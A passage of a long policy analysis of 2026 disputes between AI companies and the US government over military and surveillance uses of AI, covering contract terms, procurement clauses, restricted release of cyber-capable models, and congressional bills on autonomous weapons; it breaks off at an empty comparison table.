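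Because the amendment uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it doesn't cover information about Americans that a model collects while doing something else, which Amodei had also worried about. The clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits only what is already illegal. But that reading would make the mention of bought data nearly pointless, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect.

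The Pentagon had said it would not let a supplier restrict lawful uses, but it agreed to a clause that probably does. Perhaps officials found it easier to accept a limit presented as a clarification of the law than one presented as a company's condition. OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it opposed the supply chain risk designation.

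### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google accepted looser terms on 27 April, when it amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. Such networks handle work like mission planning and weapons targeting (Reuters, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026).

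The contract is classified, so its reported terms come from anonymous sources. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relays a report that the two sides agreed the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and ...". Google reportedly has no veto over how the government uses the models. If the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the wording would allow domestic mass surveillance as long as a person supervises it.

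OpenAI says it controls its own safety settings, whereas Google agreed to adjust its settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If both accounts are right, Google has given the government the technical control that OpenAI presents as its main protection.

The public knows less about xAI's terms. Tom's Hardware says all three companies granted the Pentagon broad classified access. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a statement in which Google said it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of AI, technology and cloud companies supporting national security. A company in a large group attracts less criticism than a sole supplier, but it also has less influence because the customer can easily do without it.

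The Pentagon wanted that outcome. Tom's Hardware reported that Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, did not want to rely on one supplier. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the department also announced two newer Gemini models for its AI portal on the day Google amended its contract.

### The term reaches civilian agencies, briefly

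On 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's order, the General Services Administration published a draft clause for AI contracts across the government. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. It also stated that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

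The draft covered refusals by the model itself, so it went further than a promise not to enforce a usage policy. However, it did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, which leaves it unclear what a company should do about a model that declines a request because of its training. The draft also allowed an agency and a supplier to revise the licence for a particular order, so a company with enough bargaining power could still have negotiated a limit.

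*GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), by the law firm Burr & Forman, places the draft in the context of the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The dispute may well have made the text stricter, but GSA could have been working on it before the breakup, since the clause is dated February and Hegseth had issued his instruction in January.

After contractors objected to the draft, GSA issued a revised version on 17 June that limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA also removed the ban on refusals based on a supplier's policies (Wiley, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, 2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted other changes.

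GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, effective 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not list a return of the "any lawful" licence among the changes. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so the clause can apply before the formal rulemaking and GSA can rescind it.

The clause still favours the government in places. It overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, as Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains. If an agency bought a model specifically to analyse personal data from brokers, the supplier might have trouble relying on a usage policy that forbids the work, and would do better to refuse the contract at the start. The government may also suspend its use of a model at any time.

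Another provision requires "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the provision to try to "force the hand of a vendor". But he considered the final text a significant improvement.

The "any lawful use" term stayed in a government-wide draft for about three months. Contractors got it removed through ordinary comments, and no company had to announce a red line. They had also complained about the draft's ban on foreign AI components and its claims on their intellectual property, so the term may not have been their main concern. GSA had less reason than the Pentagon to insist on it, because GSA was buying word processors and chatbots as well as sensitive systems. Anthropic could still sell to civilian agencies. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov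 deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that in September the company extended its offer of Claude at $1 per user to 31 October.

### When a government can replace the company that refuses

Substitution means that the customer replaces a supplier that refuses a disputed use with one that accepts it. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that companies generally gain power when others depend on them for scarce inputs.

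An AI company's power to influence an agency by refusing a use can disappear quickly. The agency will accept the refusal only if the disputed use is worth less to it than the value it would lose by moving to a worse model plus the cost of switching, such as new security tests and retraining staff.

Suppose a refusing company's model is worth $1,000 million to an agency over two years for undisputed work, and the disputed use would add $100 million. These figures and those in the table (in millions of dollars) are illustrative.

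| Suppliers willing to accept the use | Q: quality lost | C: cost of switching | Q + C | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Gives way |
| One, with a model 15% less useful | 150 | 60 | 210 | Gives way |
| Three, the best of them 3% less useful | 30 | 60 | 90 | Switches |
| Three, already connected to the agency's systems | 30 | 20 | 50 | Switches |

The agency might switch to a single willing supplier if the disputed use were worth more than $210 million. Without a willing supplier, it would lose the model and still not get that use. More suppliers would help the agency because the best of three models is likely to be closer to the original than one chosen at random. The suppliers would also compete on price, which the example ignores.

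The Pentagon's position in 2026 was closest to the third row. OpenAI signed within a day of Anthropic's final refusal, but the department needed about seven months to replace Claude, a month or so longer than planned. Switching was evidently difficult, but that didn't change the decision.

One reason is that the Pentagon kept using Claude in the meantime. If the agency in the example had to work without any model for seven of the 24 months, it would lose about $290 million more, and giving in would be cheaper than switching even with three willing suppliers. Anthropic did not threaten to cause such a gap and could not have caused one. Its offer to help with the transition was responsible in wartime, but also made Anthropic easier to replace.

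The calculation leaves V unexplained. Officials said they had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. If the disputed uses were worth almost nothing to them, they should have given way to avoid even a small switching cost. They may have wanted to keep those uses available for later. They probably also cared about the precedent, since other suppliers could ask for limits once Anthropic had won. A company can raise V by refusing publicly, because giving way then becomes more embarrassing for officials.

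### Why the companies did not refuse together

OpenAI, Google and xAI each had a reason not to insist on Anthropic's two restrictions. If all three had insisted, the Pentagon's situation would have been close to the one in the first row of the table.

In a hypothetical case, four companies each have a $200 million contract and all refuse the same use. If the Pentagon gives way, each keeps its $200 million. If one company accepts while the others hold out, it might win all $800 million. Once one has accepted, another that holds out gets nothing, while one that follows might get half. So accepting earns more money whatever the others do, even if all four would prefer the limit to hold. A company will hold out only if it values the limit, or the loyalty of its staff and customers, more than the money it gives up.

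Secrecy makes a joint promise even harder for companies to keep, because they can't check on each other when contracts are classified. Google's competitors learned of its reported terms from the press, if at all.

The companies could try to make a binding agreement to reject the same terms, but competition law discourages it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Violations can be crimes, and injured customers, including the federal government, can sue for three times their losses. A company may decide on its own to refuse terms, and may do so publicly, but it risks breaking the law if it agrees with competitors on which terms they will all reject.

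In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that a boycott of a government customer was illegal. Private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, arguing that better pay would mean better defence. The court had protected a civil-rights boycott of white merchants in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), but it distinguished that case because the lawyers were seeking more money for themselves.

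AI companies that jointly refused to support mass surveillance would fall somewhere between the two cases. Like the lawyers, they would be competitors withholding what they sell, but they would not be asking for a higher price. A court might protect them, but few company lawyers would advise taking the risk, especially when the plaintiff could be the Justice Department of an administration that had just punished Anthropic. Jointly asking Congress for a law would be much safer, because antitrust law generally doesn't apply to petitions to the government.

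Some companies and legislators tried to change the antitrust rules in 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow AI development together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called this request "moat-digging", meaning that established firms were trying to keep out competitors.

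An exemption for slowing development would not necessarily cover a joint refusal to sell existing models to the Pentagon. An administration that designated one company a supply chain risk for refusing a contract term also seems unlikely to support letting several companies refuse it together. Even if an exemption made a joint refusal legal, each company would still gain by breaking the agreement unless it included penalties that the others could enforce.

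### Employees' letters and a quiet withdrawal

Employees can act together more freely than their companies because they are not competing sellers agreeing on contract terms. Staff of OpenAI and Google had already supported Anthropic in court. On 27 April more than 560 Google employees published an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter soon had more than 600 signatories, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents.

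Google amended its contract on the day the employees' letter appeared, and news of the deal broke within hours, so the letter almost certainly came too late to affect the decision. In 2018 about 4,000 people had signed the letter against Maven, and Google let that contract lapse. The 2026 letter had roughly a seventh as many signatures, though more of the signatories may have been senior. Google's managers also had different examples to consider in 2026, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted classified work and Anthropic was in court over the consequences of refusing it.

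In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build swarms of autonomous drones that obey voice commands, following an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. The withdrawal became public only in late April. Keeping quiet helped Google avoid a fight like Anthropic's, but it also meant that other companies considering the challenge could not follow its example.

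## Withholding models and findings that could aid cyberattacks, 2026

The Pentagon could replace Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold comparable models. On 7 April 2026, while it was suing the government, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which for a while seemed better than any other model at breaking into software. Anthropic did not release it to the public and chose who could use it. Several agencies that Trump had ordered to drop Anthropic's products soon wanted access.

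### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Because this skill could help attackers as well as defenders, the company gave defenders access first so that they could find flaws before attackers did. It did this through a programme called Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in usage credits, as Quartz (2026) reported.

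Anthropic (2026) named eleven launch partners for Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. These were sensible choices, since a fix in Microsoft's code reaches everyone who runs it. But a private company decided which organisations would learn of their weaknesses first, and a hospital or water utility outside the programme had to wait for its suppliers' patches. In early June Anthropic expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to about 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. It later created three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply.

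Anthropic could enforce this refusal much better than its military restrictions, because people without access to a model can't misuse it. But the refusal ended on 9 June, only nine weeks after the first announcement, when the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or asking it about dangerous biology. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing such a model publicly.

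### How large the jump was

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, which would also have served as advertising. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests into one index, which mostly measures how well a model exploits known flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found an improvement over earlier models.

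It is harder to tell how much better the model was at finding new flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But companies were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited free software project, had reportedly used several AI scanners before trying Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

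Anthropic's lead was therefore real but probably short. The intervals for the two companies' models overlap, so it might have been very small.

### What the government enacted, drafted and requested

Within days of the announcement, agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. The office replied that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Amodei later that month. By the end of April, the NSA was using the model. The rest of the Pentagon could still use Claude, but without the latest updates, a source told Axios.

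Some of what followed took legal effect, and some exists only in press reports:

| Measure in 2026 | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Draft executive action, April | Would let agencies get around Anthropic's supply chain risk designation | Reported from unnamed sources; Trump is not known to have signed it |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Voluntary government access to new models before release | Signed |
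| Export directive, 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | In force until 30 June; the government did not publish it |
| Request to OpenAI, June | Limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers | A request, which OpenAI followed |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Safety commitments by six companies | Signed, but voluntary |
| Request to pause cryptography research | Halt the work or confine it to a small team | Reported from unnamed sources; the NSA disputes the reports |

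Axios revealed the April draft in *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026), quoting a source who called it a way to "save face and bring em back in". The White House dismissed anything not announced by the president as "pure speculation", and Reuters said in *White House drafts guidance to bypass Anthropic's risk flag* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story. Mythos gave agencies a practical motive to return to Anthropic, and they also had a legal opening because Judge Lin had already blocked Trump's government-wide ban in March.

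In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, gave another explanation for the change of course. She said that when the government regulates by contract, the agency that negotiates the contract effectively makes policy for the whole administration. Other agencies then seek exceptions because they don't want to be bound by what she called "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon". The article also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the government opposed giving Mythos to more companies because Anthropic lacked computing capacity. Anthropic denied having a shortage.

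Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), left the designation in force. Under the order, developers may give the government access to new models up to 30 days before a wider release, and the NSA runs classified tests, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The order was narrower than a version Trump had declined to sign in May, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). It contains no specifics on safety testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

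Developers may also work with the government to select "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic had launched a very similar programme, Glasswing, eight weeks earlier, and it may well have influenced the order. Government testing predates Glasswing, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the existing voluntary agreements, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to a process that began under President Biden.

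Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other models. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the restrictions on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the weaknesses.

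Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified a 2018 export-control law as the directive's likely legal basis. The law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never this broadly. Some observers suspected that the department was targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, which is hard to test while the directive remains unpublished.

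Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the June order had made government review voluntary. Anthropic promised the government more access to models before release, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the situation "an ad hoc regulatory environment". Anthropic had decided in April who could safely have its most powerful model, but by July officials had a part in that decision.

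The September accord added promises but no legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met company executives to set safety deadlines under the accord (The News International, 2026, *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*).

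### The cryptography findings

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, raised the related question of what a company should do with a dangerous discovery. In July Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described improved attacks that affected no system in use. On 30 November it published theoretical results about post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers did not consider the resulting attack practical.

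Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI also withheld details of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, they disclosed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but they were moving their own systems to post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

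The disclosures changed official advice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. On 2 December the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and cited what AI companies had privately told it. Few of the refusals since 2018 have left such direct evidence of a company's influence, but here the influence came from sharing information with the government. The advice was also confusing, because the NSA described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat". *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the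 two. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the request was weeks old and the sources were unnamed. VandeHei also reported a request from the administration, but did not know whether every company had complied. He said the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, "like a secret regulatory regime". Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that on 8 December the agency disputed the reports of a pause.

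The companies' joint statement did not mention the request or announce a pause, but it cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner who had argued against slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, because defenders need time to respond, but distinguished this from slowing discovery. Goldwasser argued that people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less research would leave weak systems in use for longer. She also did not think mathematical discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

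Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, which supports her view that others could do the same. Her argument is less convincing when the concern is theft, because a rival that steals a finding doesn't have to discover it. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. That risk may justify confining the research to a small, well-guarded team, which is part of what the NSA reportedly requested, but it is a weaker reason to stop the research.

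### What scarcity gained for Anthropic

Mythos gave Anthropic a kind of influence that its usage restrictions had not, because a rare capability makes a product more useful and its supplier harder to replace. In the substitution example, such a capability raises the quality an agency would lose by switching. Usage restrictions make a product less useful to buyers who want the forbidden use. Less than two months after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, his chief of staff met with Anthropic's chief executive.

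This influence did not extend to the original dispute, in which the Pentagon accepted neither of Anthropic's two restrictions and kept its designation of the company. Anthropic isn't known to have made access to Mythos conditional on acceptance of either restriction. Such a condition might have put more pressure on officials, but it would have meant using a tool for protecting critical infrastructure as leverage, and it would have seemed to confirm their fear of a supplier that coerced the military by threatening to withhold its products.

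The effect of withholding the model is also hard to separate from the effect of its abilities. The government would probably have wanted to test a model this good at hacking even if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April. The restriction gave officials time to react and an example of staged access to copy.

OpenAI was in a similar position by September. It announced that its Astra model had crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Any bargaining power Anthropic had gained from being alone in that position was fading before the D.C. Circuit ruled on Anthropic's designation.

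OpenAI copied Anthropic's restriction when it caught up, although it had accepted the Pentagon work that Anthropic refused. Withholding a model costs a company less than losing a customer, because the company can still sell to selected buyers, and in this case the government also wanted the limit. After the June directive, a careless release also risked a shutdown. Developers beyond the reach of US officials have less reason to hold back, and one of them could end the arrangement by releasing an equally capable model. Even then, the delay would have done some good because the flaws that Glasswing partners repaired in May would remain fixed, whereas a limit on surveillance protects few people once a competitor takes the work.

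## What Congress did with the disputed limits

The Pentagon can give work that one company refuses to a competitor, but no supplier can lawfully do work that Congress has prohibited. By early June 2026, a little over three months after Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic's products, six Democratic senators had introduced bills on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the NDAA, the yearly defence policy law. Negotiators released a compromise version on 8 December, but as of 9 December it was not yet law, and no statute completely prohibited either of the uses that Anthropic had refused.

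### What Congress required before the dispute

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA in December 2025, while Amodei and Michael were still exchanging draft contract language in private. The Institute for Law & AI counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many meant to speed up adoption. Others required the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials that would write policy on the risks of advanced AI, to assess the models it already used by a common standard, and to write guidelines for buying new ones.

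AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* also lists section 1061, which requires the department to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09. Congress set this requirement before Anthropic's objections became public, but it left the weapons rules themselves to the department.

### Gillibrand's bans

Senators had reason to publish their proposals just before 10 June, when the Senate committee finished amending its draft. The strictest was the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced in the Senate on 2 June. It would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, including those that a person watches and can stop.

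Gillibrand allowed several exceptions. The Pentagon could keep semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person selects. It could also use supervised weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons fired at objects such as missiles or drones, not people. The other exceptions covered intercepting surface-to-air missiles and using non-lethal means, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment. The defence secretary would have to certify that each excepted system had passed legal review and realistic testing.

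Most of these exceptions come from Directive 3000.09, which exempts similar weapons from senior review. Gillibrand turned those exemptions into roughly the full list of weapons the Pentagon may have.

Her limits on surveillance apply to "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, who are in the United States. The Pentagon could not use AI to link records about such a person across datasets, map the person's movements or contacts, assign a risk score, or build a dossier. These limits cover data from any source, including location records bought from a broker. They also apply to surveillance of a single person, whereas Anthropic objected to bulk surveillance. The Pentagon could still use AI for cyber defence, for warnings of specific and credible threats to its people or bases, and for surveillance of anyone who consents.

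Parts of Gillibrand's bill needed clearer wording. One exception covers activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has a documented reason, but it is unclear whether this applies to all the listed practices or only to the last one, selecting people for investigation. If it applies to all of them, the bill would allow the Pentagon to do much more. Another clause forbids the use of AI "solely on the basis of" protected speech and similar activity without specifying which use it forbids.

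The bill would also have required AI suppliers to report stolen model weights or tampering with training data within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour such as deception by a model within seven days. Michael had feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude. A reporting duty wouldn't stop a supplier who meant to deceive the Pentagon, but it is a more ordinary response to that fear than excluding the company.

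### Kelly's and Schiff's rules for weapons

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia on the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Kelly introduced in the Senate on 4 June. The bill mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", meaning that they understand the weapon, can supervise or stop it, and can keep its use within the law. It does not ban any weapon or address surveillance.

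Two qualifications weaken this requirement. The design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and a weapon needs supervision and a way to stop it only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a drone to work without a radio link and then argue that supervision isn't appropriate for that design.

Kelly's procedural rules are firmer. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify any weapon that can pick and attack targets unsupervised before the Pentagon fielded it. Independent testers would first try to jam and deceive the weapon, and a significant software update would require new tests. Operators could report problems without fear of reprisal and would have to keep practising target identification by hand. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting,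 and an office to reduce harm to civilians.

Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* in the Senate on 8 June. The bill defines a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. The directive uses "select and engage", so Schiff's "or" would cover many more systems. For every engagement, the Pentagon would have to name a commander who is legally accountable, however much the AI contributed. The bill would bar the weapon from extending its own target list, area or time limit.

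Schiff's bill would also have made older department policy harder to change. It requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, "as in effect on January 1, 2025". The Pentagon probably adopted those principles sooner because Google withdrew from Maven, and they would have gained statutory force if Congress had passed the bill.

The differences matter most when a weapon loses contact with its operator. In a hypothetical case, a drone searches a stretch of coast for mobile missile launchers. An officer has approved the area and the type of target, but jamming cuts the radio link before the drone finds anything. Anthropic's restriction would have kept Claude out of the drone, and Gillibrand's bill would have barred the Pentagon from buying the drone. Under Kelly's bill, the drone could attack if the testing director had certified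 it.

Under Schiff's bill, an unmanned weapon that loses communications may not choose and attack targets that an operator has not already selected. That should stop the drone from firing, although a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the officer had selected the launchers by approving that type of target. The directive already has a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, and the bill extends it to autonomous ones.

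Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced a separate bill, and Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced theirs on 8 June. Coons and Reed were in the best position to get their text adopted because Reed was the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee and Coons was the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence spending bill.

### What the Senate committee approved

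The Republican majority accepted a text that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, according to Liang, and also includes substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. The text would require the Pentagon to ensure that its personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive, and can exercise "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase of Kelly's.

The committee tried to specify what these phrases require. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, and end its use of force. The system must have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control. It must also give them enough data to monitor it, and record which targets it selected and why. Investigators of a strike like the one on the school in Minab could use these records to find out whether the software or the officer made the mistake.

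The text would also turn the directive's senior review into a statutory duty. The board that Hegseth set up in January could not then waive the review. Trump's order to update the directive would also matter less, because the department could not delete the review.

Testing is a weaker point. The committee assigned the operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's proposed funding by two-thirds. With that cut, the office might approve weapons after superficial tests, or take so long that commanders ask for exceptions.

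The committee would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, as would Kelly's bill. A near miss, such as a drone that locks on to an ambulance before an operator stops it, normally leaves no victims to complain. Unless someone has a duty to record it, other units using the same software may never hear of it.

The plainest prohibition in the text would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. Gillibrand also wanted to keep AI out of selecting nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt that limit. An AI system could therefore recommend which city or missile silo to strike as long as a person decided whether to launch. The president would have very little time to question such a recommendation during an attack.

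### Encouragement for autonomous weapons

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It also provides for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, which would train forces and develop ways to use the technology. Liang writes that the Pentagon would have to create the command, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's own summary refers to "permitting" it. Either way, the committee expected the military to have many more of these weapons.

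Encouraging the weapons is compatible with regulating them. Air forces fly more when their aircraft crash less often, and Kelly's aviation model rests on the same idea. But Anthropic wanted the weapons to be reliable first, whereas the committee asked the Pentagon to expand its use of them while testing them.

On domestic surveillance, Liang judged the committee's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. That is clearly true of Gillibrand's bill, which lists forbidden kinds of analysis, but not of Kelly's, which has no such protections. Congress had dealt with this issue before, when the House passed a bill on buying data from brokers in 2024. The subject may have been harder to agree on, because limits on bought data would affect intelligence work that agencies already do.

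### The House provisions

The House started from different concerns. In a print of its cyber subcommittee's proposals, the House Armed Services Committee listed three sections that bear on the dispute. Section 1501 would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, section 1512 would create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, and section 1513 is titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems".

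A requirement to update policy would constrain the department less than the Senate committee's rules if the department writes the new policy itself. Trump's June memorandum had already ordered an update of the directive, so that requirement alone would not have changed much. The Senate committee's rules would have set a minimum that later updates had to meet.

The incident programme was the House provision closest to the Senate text. MeriTalk reported that it would track and fix problems in all the department's AI systems, from development to operation. It would cover more than weapons failures and might include an office assistant that leaks personnel files. The deployment framework would speed up security approval for models on the department's AI platforms, which would also make it easier to replace a supplier that refuses to allow a particular use.

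The full committee sent its bill on with 12 votes against, all from Democrats, and the House passed the NDAA on 22 July.

### The compromise of December

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says the compromise came from its own June draft and the bill the House had passed. The committee's rules on weapons therefore seem to have gone into the negotiations without a vote of the full Senate. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to include strong safeguards, which suggests that supporters did not consider the matter settled.

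The first two titles of the negotiated *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on procurement and research, have no section on human judgment over weapons, but several sections promote autonomy. Section 113 concerns standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and section 226 sets requirements for autonomy in unmanned ships. Section 234 creates a pilot programme for protecting the data used in AI systems.

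These two titles contain no human-judgment rules, but the negotiators may have kept them elsewhere in the bill. The House had put its policy section in title XV, on cyberspace, and the compromise has nine divisions, one of them a separate act for the intelligence agencies, so rules on weapons or surveillance could be in any of the later parts. No provision in the compromise is binding until both chambers pass the bill and Trump signs it.

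The negotiators were also cautious about the war with Iran. Their bill authorises about $1.14 trillion for defence but sets no limits on the war, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). Limits on weapons are a separate issue, but legislators who could not agree to restrict a war already under way may also have struggled to agree on firm limits for the weapons used in it.

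### Anthropic's restrictions beside the June texts

The table sets Anthropic's restrictions against the Senate committee's June draft and Gillibrand's bill, the strictest of the proposals.

| Question | Anthropic's restrictions | Senate committee draft | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
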